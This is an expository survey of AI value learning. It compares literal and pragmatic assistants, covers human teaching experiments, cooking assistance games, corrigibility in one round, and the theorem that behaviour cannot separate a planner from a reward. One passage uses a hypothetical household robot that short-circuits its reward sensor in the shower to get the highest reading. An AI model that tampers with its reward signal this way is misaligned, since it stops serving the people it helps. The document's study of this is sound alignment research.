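The argument applies to any task, and the recursion need not start with literal players. The same ranking holds between any level and the next.

"Improving response" is a much weaker assumption than "best response". It allows the person to be clumsy, biased or forgetful, provided that her attempt to teach does no worse with a literal assistant than not teaching at all. Someone who overacts and leaves the assistant more confused than a plain walk would have done violates even this assumption. "Best response" requires the assistant to know exactly the policy of the human at its level and to find the best possible reply. The pragmatic assistant's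 place at the top of the ranking is therefore guaranteed only with a human who teaches exactly as the model describes.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assistant is safer when nobody knows whether people will teach, because a literal assistant paired with a teacher always does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant paired with a non-teacher. The inequality is correct, but it compares two different people, and part of the gap comes from the teacher being a better partner. A designer can choose only the assistant, so she needs to compare numbers within a row of the table. In the grass example, switching from a literal to a pragmatic assistant gains 0.10 with a person who teaches and loses 0.10 with a person who doesn't, so the pragmatic assistant is the better choice if more than half of people teach. The theorem guarantees a gain in one row and a loss in the other, but it doesn't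 establish which is larger or how many people are in each row.

### What people did when asked to teach

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with workers recruited online. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some had only to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. Reaching the goal was enough to identify it, yet those showing it still chose more informative routes. They entered the goal from the more distinctive side on average 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 for the others. They also swerved more on the way to one goal, where the model predicted no difference between the groups, so people evidently teach in ways that the model does not include. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve was meant to signal a direct move towards the goal.

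Ho and colleagues excluded two of the 60 participants in the second experiment because of missing data. The grid contained a goal worth 10 points and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2), which makes eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. The literal group collected points worth two cents each. The teaching group did the same, but also earned whatever another person scored on a different grid after watching them.

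The literal group took efficient routes. The teaching group detoured to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth over the boundary between two safe colours. A standard IRL algorithm, which is in effect a literal assistant, learned the rewards better from the teaching group. This result with real people supports the second inequality in the ranking, that teaching helps even a literal assistant.

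Milli and Dragan used the data from this experiment to test the rest of the ranking. Their literal human follows the Boltzmann formula at each step. Their pedagogic human does too, but its reward includes a bonus whenever a step raises the literal assistant's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan took the parameters from a later study by Ho's group, which had fitted them to the same demonstrations. Each assistant inferred the most probable of the eight reward functions from a demonstration, and its score was how often it was right.

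The pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal assistant did with the teaching group, as the theorem requires. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the teaching group, for whom the pragmatic assistant was built. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic assistant's predicted advantage did not appear. It did appear with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so it was missing with the human teachers because they did not behave as the model assumes.

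Not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent teach, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two ways of acting from step to step. An even mixture best described the teaching group as a whole, but individuals varied a lot. When the simulation included that variation, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

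This explains only part of the result. In the simulations, a pragmatic assistant with 90 per cent accuracy still outperformed the literal one. With real people it did not, so their behaviour must also differ from the pedagogic model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. Milli and Dragan consider robustness to these unknown differences the main reason to prefer a literal assistant.

The experiment's participants taught another person and got no feedback on what the learner had understood. Someone who works with the same assistant for weeks can see which of her hints it picks up. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about first encounters but little about later ones.

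One possible remedy is for the assistant to be unsure whether the person is teaching. In the grass example, an assistant that gives a probability q to teaching ends up with a belief of (1 − q)/(3 − q) that grass is allowed, which is 0.2 when q is one half. A guess about the person's intentions therefore never makes it certain. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, similarly object that robots usually assign the human a single interaction strategy. On the tile data, however, the pragmatic assistant's inferences were no more accurate when Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, even though that model predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either pure model.

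### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small counterexample, which carries over to the lunch counter. Nine customers choose between salad, soup and cake. Three of them value health, and of these two take salad and one takes soup. Six value taste, and of these two take soup and four take cake. The assistant considers the two values equally likely beforehand, and there are two human models it might use:

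| | Salad | Soup | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values health (both models) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Values taste (model 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Values taste (model 2) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the customers' behaviour exactly. It predicts the nine choices better than model 2 because the product of the probabilities it gives them is four times as high.

To score the inferences, multiply the probabilities that the assistant gives to each customer's true value after seeing her lunch. Salad and cake settle the matter under either model, so only the three soup-eaters count. Model 1 gives soup the same probability under both values, which leaves the assistant at 1/2 for each of the three customers, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, soup points to taste with probability 2/3. That is wrong for one customer and right for two, so the product is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148.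 The model that predicts behaviour worse infers values better. (Milli and Dragan print the last product as 1/3 × (2/3)³, about 0.099, which would undo their claim, but the nine choices they list give 4/27.)

In this example, the worse predictor infers values better because the assistant's prior is wrong. Two thirds of the customers value taste, but the assistant assumes half do, and model 2's mistake about soup happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 on taste, model 1, the better predictor, scores 0.148 and model 2 scores 0.128. If the prior and the human model were both exactly right, no other model could be expected to infer better.

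No real human model is exactly right, though, and among imperfect models, the one that predicts behaviour better can easily be worse at inferring rewards. Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between the probabilities that a model gives to the same action under different rewards. A predictive score also counts how well the model predicts behaviour that is the same under every reward. The assistant in the first section that expected the woman to take any cake she could see might predict her lunches very well, but it learned nothing about her values. A designer who chooses a human model by how well it predicts people may therefore pick one that infers rewards poorly. Milli and Dragan mention fitting the model directly to the accuracy of its inferences, but this takes more computation, because each inference sums over all the candidate rewards. It also requires people whose true rewards the designer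 already knows.

### Who does the work in the cooking tasks

Before this test, most of the evidence for the pragmatic assistant came from simulated cooking. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) solved assistance games in which a person wants one of several meals and a robot helps without knowing which. Their pedagogic human acts noisily and teaches the robot only to the extent that doing so leads to a better meal. With four recipes and β = 5, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal pair. At β = 1, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, because the human was too erratic to send a clear signal.

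One of their scenarios shows that the robot's interpretation alone can determine whether it learns what the person wants. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. In the second turn she waits. A person who wanted salad and knew that the robot was learning would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot takes her waiting as evidence that she wants soup and finishes the dish. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants.

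The comparison between 97 and 46 per cent changes both players, so it cannot show how much each contributes to the gain. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) separates the two effects. Its main contribution is a much faster way to solve these games, which also works when the human is not perfectly rational, as long as her choices depend on the value of her options. In the paper's simplest example, a literal human who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread, so her first move often doesn't reveal which meal she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, but here it is the clearest way to signal that she wants a sandwich.

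Malik and colleagues then paired simulated humans with robots that held various human models, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The figures are the proportion of correct meals:

| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects noise | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
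| Teaches, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't teach, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour matters far more than the robot's model of it. Averaged over the robots, success falls from 0.94 in the top row to 0.41 in the bottom row, while averaged over the humans, three of the four robots score about 0.76. A literal robot that expected no errors did as well with teachers as the pragmatic robots. Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of human, half of which had a liking for waiting unrelated to the recipe, and pairs with a teaching human again did much better. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do better to make robots that are easy to teach than robots that expect teaching.

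The results in the table mostly match the ranking. In the bottom row, the robot with the correct model does best, and the pragmatic robots score 7 to 13 points lower because they expect teaching that the human doesn't provide. In the row above, a pragmatic robot scores 0.74 and the robot with the correct model scores 0.70. A true best response cannot do worse on average, so that gap must come from chance or from an inexact solution.

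Whether a designer should choose the pragmatic robot depends on which literal robot is the alternative. If people are noisy and both robots expect noise, the pragmatic one gains 22 points with teachers and loses 7 or 8 with everyone else, so it is the better choice on average if more than about a quarter of people teach. Compared with the literal robot that expects no errors, it gains or loses almost nothing.

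Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study, which they call "very preliminary". Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. The experimenters told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching. Across all tasks, participants made more correct meals with the student, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). It was significant with five possible recipes and absent with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student.

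Many participants reported behaving similarly with both robots. One participant was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with either one. If people teach both robots, the pragmatic robot models them correctly, which may be why it did better here and not on the tile data. But the cooking game lasted two turns and had an obvious way to teach, and the participants were mostly young men with technical training who knew that one robot would interpret their choices as teaching.

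### When no action can correct the assistant

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan by asking what a person can do about an assistant that starts with the wrong idea.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third and the robot the fourth. A low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The robot's prior probability that the person wants the low shape is b.

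The person wants the low shape, so she places her block at the side. A literal human who wants the low shape always does this, and one who wants the tall shape does it half the time. The literal robot's belief in the low shape becomes

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This example has the same structure as the grass example. The side block corresponds to the pavement, and choosing either one fits both hypotheses. At b = 1/2 the formula gives 2/3, the same probability that the literal assistant assigns to grass being forbidden after the human walks on the pavement.

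Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A higher β cannot raise the ceiling, because the calculation already assumes a human who makes no mistakes. The robot places its block for the low shape only if its belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the robot's belief after the side block is 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it by putting its own block at the side. No move gets her the low shape, even though she knows what she wants and the robot is trying to help her.

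More generally, suppose her true goal has k best actions, all of which are also among the m best actions for a rival goal. If the prior on the true goal is b, the literal belief in it after one action can be at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If k and m are equal, the belief does not change. A longer task could help, since each further side block in a similar choice would double the odds on the true goal, but this game ends after one move.

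The pragmatic robot avoids this ceiling. It reasons about a human who expects a literal robot to respond to her, and it assumes that the literal robot is slightly erratic. A person who wants the tall shape can start with either block, but if she starts at the side, the literal robot may follow her there and spoil the shape. She therefore starts on top, which makes the right reply more likely. A person who wants the low shape starts at the side, because a block on top would already be wrong. The two goals now lead to different actions, so after a side block the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the low shape, however small b was.

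This result holds only if the pedagogic human is perfectly rational in the limit and the literal robot she imagines is erratic. With b = 0.2 and a rationality parameter of 1 for the imagined robot, the formulas give the pragmatic belief in the low shape after a side block as about 0.42 if the human's β is 2, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. If b is below 1/3, an imagined robot that always gave its best reply would build the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer one block to the other. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, her reason to signal shrinks exponentially, and her own rationality has to grow faster than that for her choice of block to stay informative.

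The other condition is that the human can signal her goal without reducing the pair's reward. Each possible goal needs its own signalling actions, which the pedagogic human would not choose for any other goal, and those actions must still let the pair earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games action-separable and prove that in them the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human are an optimal pair after one round of the recursion, so further levels add nothing. A short algorithm checks whether a game qualifies. The paperclip factory from the first section does not, because the human gives up 0.02 on her own turn to steer the robot.

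The starting point of the recursion also matters, because a game can have several stable conventions, like the two at the lunch counter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac choose between them by starting from the literal human, whose behaviour each side can work out independently. A side block means "low" because a literal human who wants the low shape could not have done anything else.

Their answer to the worry about people who don't teach is that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control. Their own payoffs can test this. Take b = 0.2, and suppose that one in five people really do want the low shape. The average points are:

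| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which suits four people in five. The pragmatic robot builds the low shape for everyone who wants it, but also for half of the literal humans who want the tall one, because they happened to start at the side. When b is below 1/3, which is exactly when the ceiling prevents correction, literal humans average 2(1 − b) with the literal robot and 1 + b with the pragmatic one. They do better with the literal robot, so Milli and Dragan's worry stands. Across all people, the pragmatic robot does at least as well on average if at least half of them teach when b = 0.2, or at least 78 per cent when b = 0.1.

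These averages assume the robot's prior is correct, but the main reason to want a correctable robot is that its prior may be wrong. If the robot still starts with a prior of 0.2 but half of people want the low shape, literal humans average 1 point with the literal robot and 1.5 with the pragmatic one. The pragmatic robot does better whenever more than a third of people want the low shape, even if nobody is teaching it.

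The two robots also differ in what a disappointed person can do next time. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the low one from a pragmatic robot can learn to put her block on top first. Someone who wanted the low shape from a literal robot that keeps its prior has no better move to learn, because neither move gets her that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by computation, without human participants, so no one has yet measured how many people would discover that they should put their block on top first, or how many wrong shapes they would put up with before then.

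## Why behaviour cannot separate the planner from the reward

So far a designer has always chosen the human model, and the assistant has used it to infer the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the assistant cannot learn both from behaviour alone, however much it observes. A wrong guess about how people choose may therefore persist. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when several explanations fit the data, doesn't help.

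### One policy, many decompositions

Their framework describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias. Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β is nearly a planner in this sense, except that it returns probabilities where Armstrong and Mindermann's planners return one definite action in each state. A decomposition of a policy π is any pair (p, R) for which

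$$p(R) = \pi$$

and such a pair is compatible with π.

The observer in this framework has far more information than any real assistant. It knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to split the policy into the planner p and the reward R.

Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy π, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so every R is compatible with π. The behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to a compatible pair.

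Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and the planner in it looks like a trick. But the designer at the lunch counter who assumed that the woman takes any cake she can see, whatever she values, was using almost the same planner. Suppose now that she takes cake at every lunch without exception. Here are three people she might be:

| | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Lunch to order for her |
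|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | takes the lunch with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | cake |
| Anti-rational salad-lover | takes the lunch with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | salad |
| Indifferent | takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | either |

All three rows predict cake with certainty. If the assistant starts by giving them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, Bayes' rule multiplies each by 1 every time the woman takes cake, so the probabilities are unchanged after a thousand lunches. The planner in the last row also fits a woman who wants salad but always takes cake.

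In terms of the update, the assistant needs the probability of the policy under each reward function, which is a sum over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

Without a prior P(p) over planners, this quantity is undefined. If every planner is equally likely, it has the same value for every R, so the assistant learns nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. Here the reward function is the "ought" and the behaviour is the "is".

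### Ambiguities that do less harm

Behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards even when people make no mistakes, but part of that doubt is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, does not change optimal behaviour in any environment. Someone whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 acts exactly like someone whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The scale mattered for Ana and Ben's office heating only because the assistant had to compare two people. More generally, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in the intended use.

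An experimenter can remove another part of the doubt by changing the agent's environment. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls settles the question. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y too.

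If the experimenter could build any environment, she would need very few to find each state's reward on a scale from worst to best. She first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other in its pair. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The value of α at which the agent switches its choice gives that state's reward, and she finds it by halving the range of α in each experiment. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments.

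In practice, nobody can change an environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only move walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of their methods that used a single maze got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 points. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal when the reward is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh do not require their algorithm to recognise this case.

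Economists face a related problem when they estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey their methods alongside those of IRL. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Then the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\, T(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

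produces the same behaviour as r. The person receives a bonus for entering a state with a high h and pays it back on leaving. One commuter might value only reaching the station, while another also enjoys each turning that leads towards it, with the bonuses cancelling along the way. They walk the same route every day. If a street closes and one of those turnings now leads to a dead end, the second commuter still has a reason to take it and the first does not. However rich the data from the old street plan, they cannot separate the two, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises.

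Observing behaviour in a second environment can remove ambiguity about the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the same holds for several experts who share a reward, and a weaker condition that is enough to predict good behaviour in a new environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains in CIRL because both players stay in one environment.

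All these methods assume that the person maximises reward, either exactly or with Boltzmann noise. Without that assumption, changing the environment doesn't help separate the planner from the reward. In every maze, an agent that minimises its reward moves the same way as one that maximises the negative of that reward. If Amin and Singh's experimenter tested the minimising agent, her 21 experiments would give her a precise estimate of the negative of its reward.

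### What the ambiguity can cost

An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function still has to do something. Write V_R(π) for the value of policy π under reward R, and −R for the reward function with every sign reversed. A policy that collects 5 points under R collects −5 under −R. Let M be the value of the best policy under R and m the value of the worst. Then

$$\text{regret under } R = M - V_R(\pi), \qquad \text{regret under } -R = V_R(\pi) - m$$

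The two regrets add up to M − m whatever policy the assistant follows, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, M − m is the largest possible regret for any policy under any reward function. So whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of that maximum under some reward function.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, first proved this bound for a machine that observes its true reward only through a channel that may distort it. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest reading. If any distortion is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading or the reading from baking cakes is false. For each true reward and distortion, a mirror-image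 reward with a matching distortion produces the same readings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to human behaviour by treating it as a distorted version of what would be best for the person, with the planner as the distortion.

At the lunch counter, the widest gap is between a woman who values cake at 1 and salad at −1 and a woman with the opposite values. An assistant that always orders cake loses nothing with the first and 2 points per lunch with the second. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 point on average with either, which is half the worst-case loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In its two-state example, the best policy alternates between the states and loses half the attainable value under either reward.

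The bound applies only to the worst case. An assistant that assigns a probability of one in a million to the human being an anti-rational salad-lover can order cake with almost no expected loss. The practical question is whether anything other than an assumption about human planning would justify such a low probability.

### Three cheap decompositions

Scientists often face this kind of problem and usually prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann make this preference precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. It would therefore favour the sensible decomposition if that decomposition had a shorter program than the odd ones.

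Armstrong and Mindermann find that three odd decompositions are among the shortest of all. Each exists for any policy π, and they correspond to the three people at the lunch counter:

- **The indifferent planner.** The planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- **The greedy planner.** The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
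- **The anti-greedy planner.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

These planner-reward pairs all reproduce π exactly, but none is a plausible account of a person. They are short because each consists of the policy and a few lines of code to wrap it. Every other compatible pair must also contain the policy, since applying its planner to its reward yields π. Suppose the shortest program for a person's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and that it takes 100 bits to apply a planner to a reward or to wrap a policy up as a planner. No compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because applying its planner to its reward would then give a program for the policy of less than 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent planner with zero reward needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the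 shortest compatible pair.

The general proof has the same structure. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if turning any pair into one of these three, or reversing its signs, adds at most a small constant c to its length. In a reasonable language, each of the three degenerate decompositions is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with π.

### The reversed reward

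Excluding those three by hand would take only a few bits, but another rival remains that comes with every decomposition, including the sensible one. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a planner p and a reward R are compatible with the observed behaviour, so are −p and −R, where −p acts on any reward as p would act on its negative. In a reasonable language, the shortest descriptions of the two pairs differ in length by at most a constant c bits.

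Two decompositions explain why the student starts her paper too late. In the natural one, she wants to finish on time but underestimates the work. In the reversed one, she wants to miss the deadline, but her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants and underestimates the work. The reversed decomposition keeps the planning fallacy and every other detail of the natural one, adding only a couple of minus signs. An assistant that believed the reversed decomposition would help her miss the deadline.

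The guarantee of "at most c bits" still allows one pair to be far more probable than another. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 20 bits shorter than its rival is about a million times more probable, and because both fit the behaviour perfectly, no behavioural evidence can change those odds. A language with a short command for "largest" and none for "smallest" would favour the hypothesis that people pursue what they want over the hypothesis that they pursue the opposite, perhaps overwhelmingly. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that simplicity does not distinguish the two consistently across reasonable languages, but an assistant has to use a particular language, which may well favour one of them clearly. The assistant's view of human nature would then depend on which commands a programmer happened to include.

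### Is the sensible decomposition longer?

The argument so far leaves open whether the decomposition that people would endorse is also among the shortest. If it were the shortest of all, a simplicity prior would choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, but they support this only informally. They point out that anyone who could define that decomposition precisely would have nearly solved the problem already.

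Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence is that human judgements about rationality are intricate and vary. In experiments on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full decomposition has to specify how large this effect is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices violate standard decision theory, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The order of questions also alters how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple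 rule that separates preference from error.

These observations show that the sensible decomposition is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and every compatible pair has to reproduce all of it. The comparison therefore depends only on how much complexity each pair adds beyond that of the behaviour. Evolution and upbringing may have made people pursue goals imperfectly, in which case the shortest program for a person's policy might well describe her goals and her imperfections. The degenerate decompositions would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each would contain a copy of that program and a little more. The proofs about degenerate decompositions do not rule this out.

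The length of a compatible planner-reward pair is roughly the length of the policy plus the number of bits needed to pick out that pair once the policy is known. The conjecture is that this second number is large. People disagree about the same behaviour, which suggests that the number is not zero, since someone must specify whose judgement to follow, but it might still be small. "Count as errors whatever the person would call errors if asked this question" is a short instruction, because a complete policy includes the person's answer. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the answer depends on how and when someone asks. That is true, but specifying one way of asking may not take many bits.

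Their conjecture is stronger than they need. If the sensible pair were only 30 bits longer than the indifferent planner, its prior odds would be about a billion to one against. If it is instead the shortest program, the prior could favour it by similar odds. Nobody can compute these lengths for a real person, so the question is open, and an assistant's designers could not rely on either answer.

### Whether the argument condemns physics too

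Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. For example, the initial conditions could be an empty void, and the law could be a list of everything that will ever happen. If simplicity fails to rule out degenerate splits of human behaviour into a planner and a reward, it seems to fail in physics too, where most scientists trust it.

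*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds with the example of two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No data can distinguish them, but an engineer can use either. Two decompositions of a person into a planner and a reward also make identical predictions, but an assistant keeps only the reward, because its purpose is to get the person what she values more effectively than she does herself. The rational cake-lover and the anti-rational salad-lover both choose cake, but the assistant should order cake for the first and salad for the second.

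This answers the objection as it applies to the reversed reward, but it does less to defend the conjecture about length. Physicists also use their laws to work out what would have happened in situations that never occurred, and there the choice between a real law and a list of events matters. If simplicity is a good enough guide for them in those cases, the existence of short degenerate pairs alone doesn't show that simplicity would mislead an assistant about people.

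### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long a program takes to run, but human brains have to make decisions quickly. The greedy planner looks inefficient because, to choose among 100 actions, it checks the reward of each, and every check runs the whole policy again. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider two measures that count running time. One adds the logarithm of the time to the length of the program, so repeating the work 100 times adds fewer than 7 bits. The other adds the time itself, so the repetition could increase the total enormously.

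Armstrong and Mindermann remove this waste by giving the planner the program that computes the reward function, not only the function's values. The planner can then check whether the program has the form "1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise", and if so, run π once and take the action it outputs. With this change, the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions have nearly the same complexity as the policy under both measures. The indifferent planner doesn't need the change because it ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and the result for the greedy and anti-greedy planners depends on letting planners read programs.

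Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the greedy planner is among the simplest planners and the indifferent planner comes with the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest could still satisfy the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most such proposals they have heard come from a wish to escape the theorem and have no independent justification.

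It is more natural to require one planner to explain behaviour across many tasks. Suppose a woman walks to the bakery from wherever she is, and finds a new route whenever the council closes a street. Suppose also that her reward depends only on where she is and stays the same across street plans. The greedy planner then fails, because most steps towards the bakery are not rewarding in themselves. The indifferent planner also fails if it must return a single policy for each street plan, because she takes different routes when her goal changes, for example on days when she wants the library. But a planner that always acts against her wishes, paired with a wish to avoid the bakery (or the library on library days), still produces the same routes in every street plan and on every day.

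Breaking this last tie requires a task in which the observer already knows what the person wants. If an experimenter pays her a pound for each coin and she collects them, her planner does not reverse that reward. Inferring that she also pursues her goals in other tasks requires assuming that she plans the same way in them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and mentions several methods that rely on tasks with known rewards.

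### How much the observer knows

The result still matters in practice, even though no assistant will ever know a person's complete policy. In a comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post that gives a shorter version of the argument, the post's author replies that knowing the policy makes the problem easier. If complete knowledge of behaviour does not determine the reward, partial knowledge cannot determine it either. Real observers also have to guess how a person would act in unfamiliar situations, which depends on what she believes about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses how far observed behaviour determines those beliefs.

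Degenerate decompositions also work when the observer has only partial data and must predict new behaviour. A degenerate pair can build the best available prediction of the policy into its planner and so match its accuracy. If "she wants bread and knows the streets" is the best summary of her walks, the indifferent planner can contain that summary as a rule for how she acts, while the reward stays at zero.

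The result also applies to what people say about themselves. A woman who takes cake and says with a sigh that she should have had the salad seems to be telling the assistant that choosing cake was a mistake. But her remark is part of her policy too. The indifferent planner would produce the same choice and remark, and so would the planner of a woman who loves cake and likes to appear health-conscious. To treat the remark as evidence about her reward, the assistant must assume that she means it.

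Even complete knowledge of the mechanism that produces the behaviour can leave several readings of the planner and reward open. The blog post describes a machine whose entire program is to press button B0 until somebody outside presses a button X, then press B1 until somebody presses X again, and so on. This program is consistent with three readings. The machine may want B0 pressed, and X overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It may want B1 pressed, and X frees it from constraints. Or it may always be rational, and X changes what it enjoys.

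In another example the mechanism does help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls, either to win money or to please Bob by losing to him. If the program in her head calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to please him. But this reading relies on the labels in the program. For a real brain, someone would first have to establish that a particular pattern of activity represents the chance of winning.

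### What economists recover, and how

Economists do recover both rewards and some features of planning from behaviour, but they need further restrictions to do so. Rawat and Rust are just as pessimistic about the general problem. A person's choices depend on her rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about what her actions lead to. By their count, a model with ten states and two actions has 211 unknown numbers, and her choices provide only 10 from which to estimate them. Without those restrictions, several combinations of rewards, discount factor and beliefs fit the same choices.

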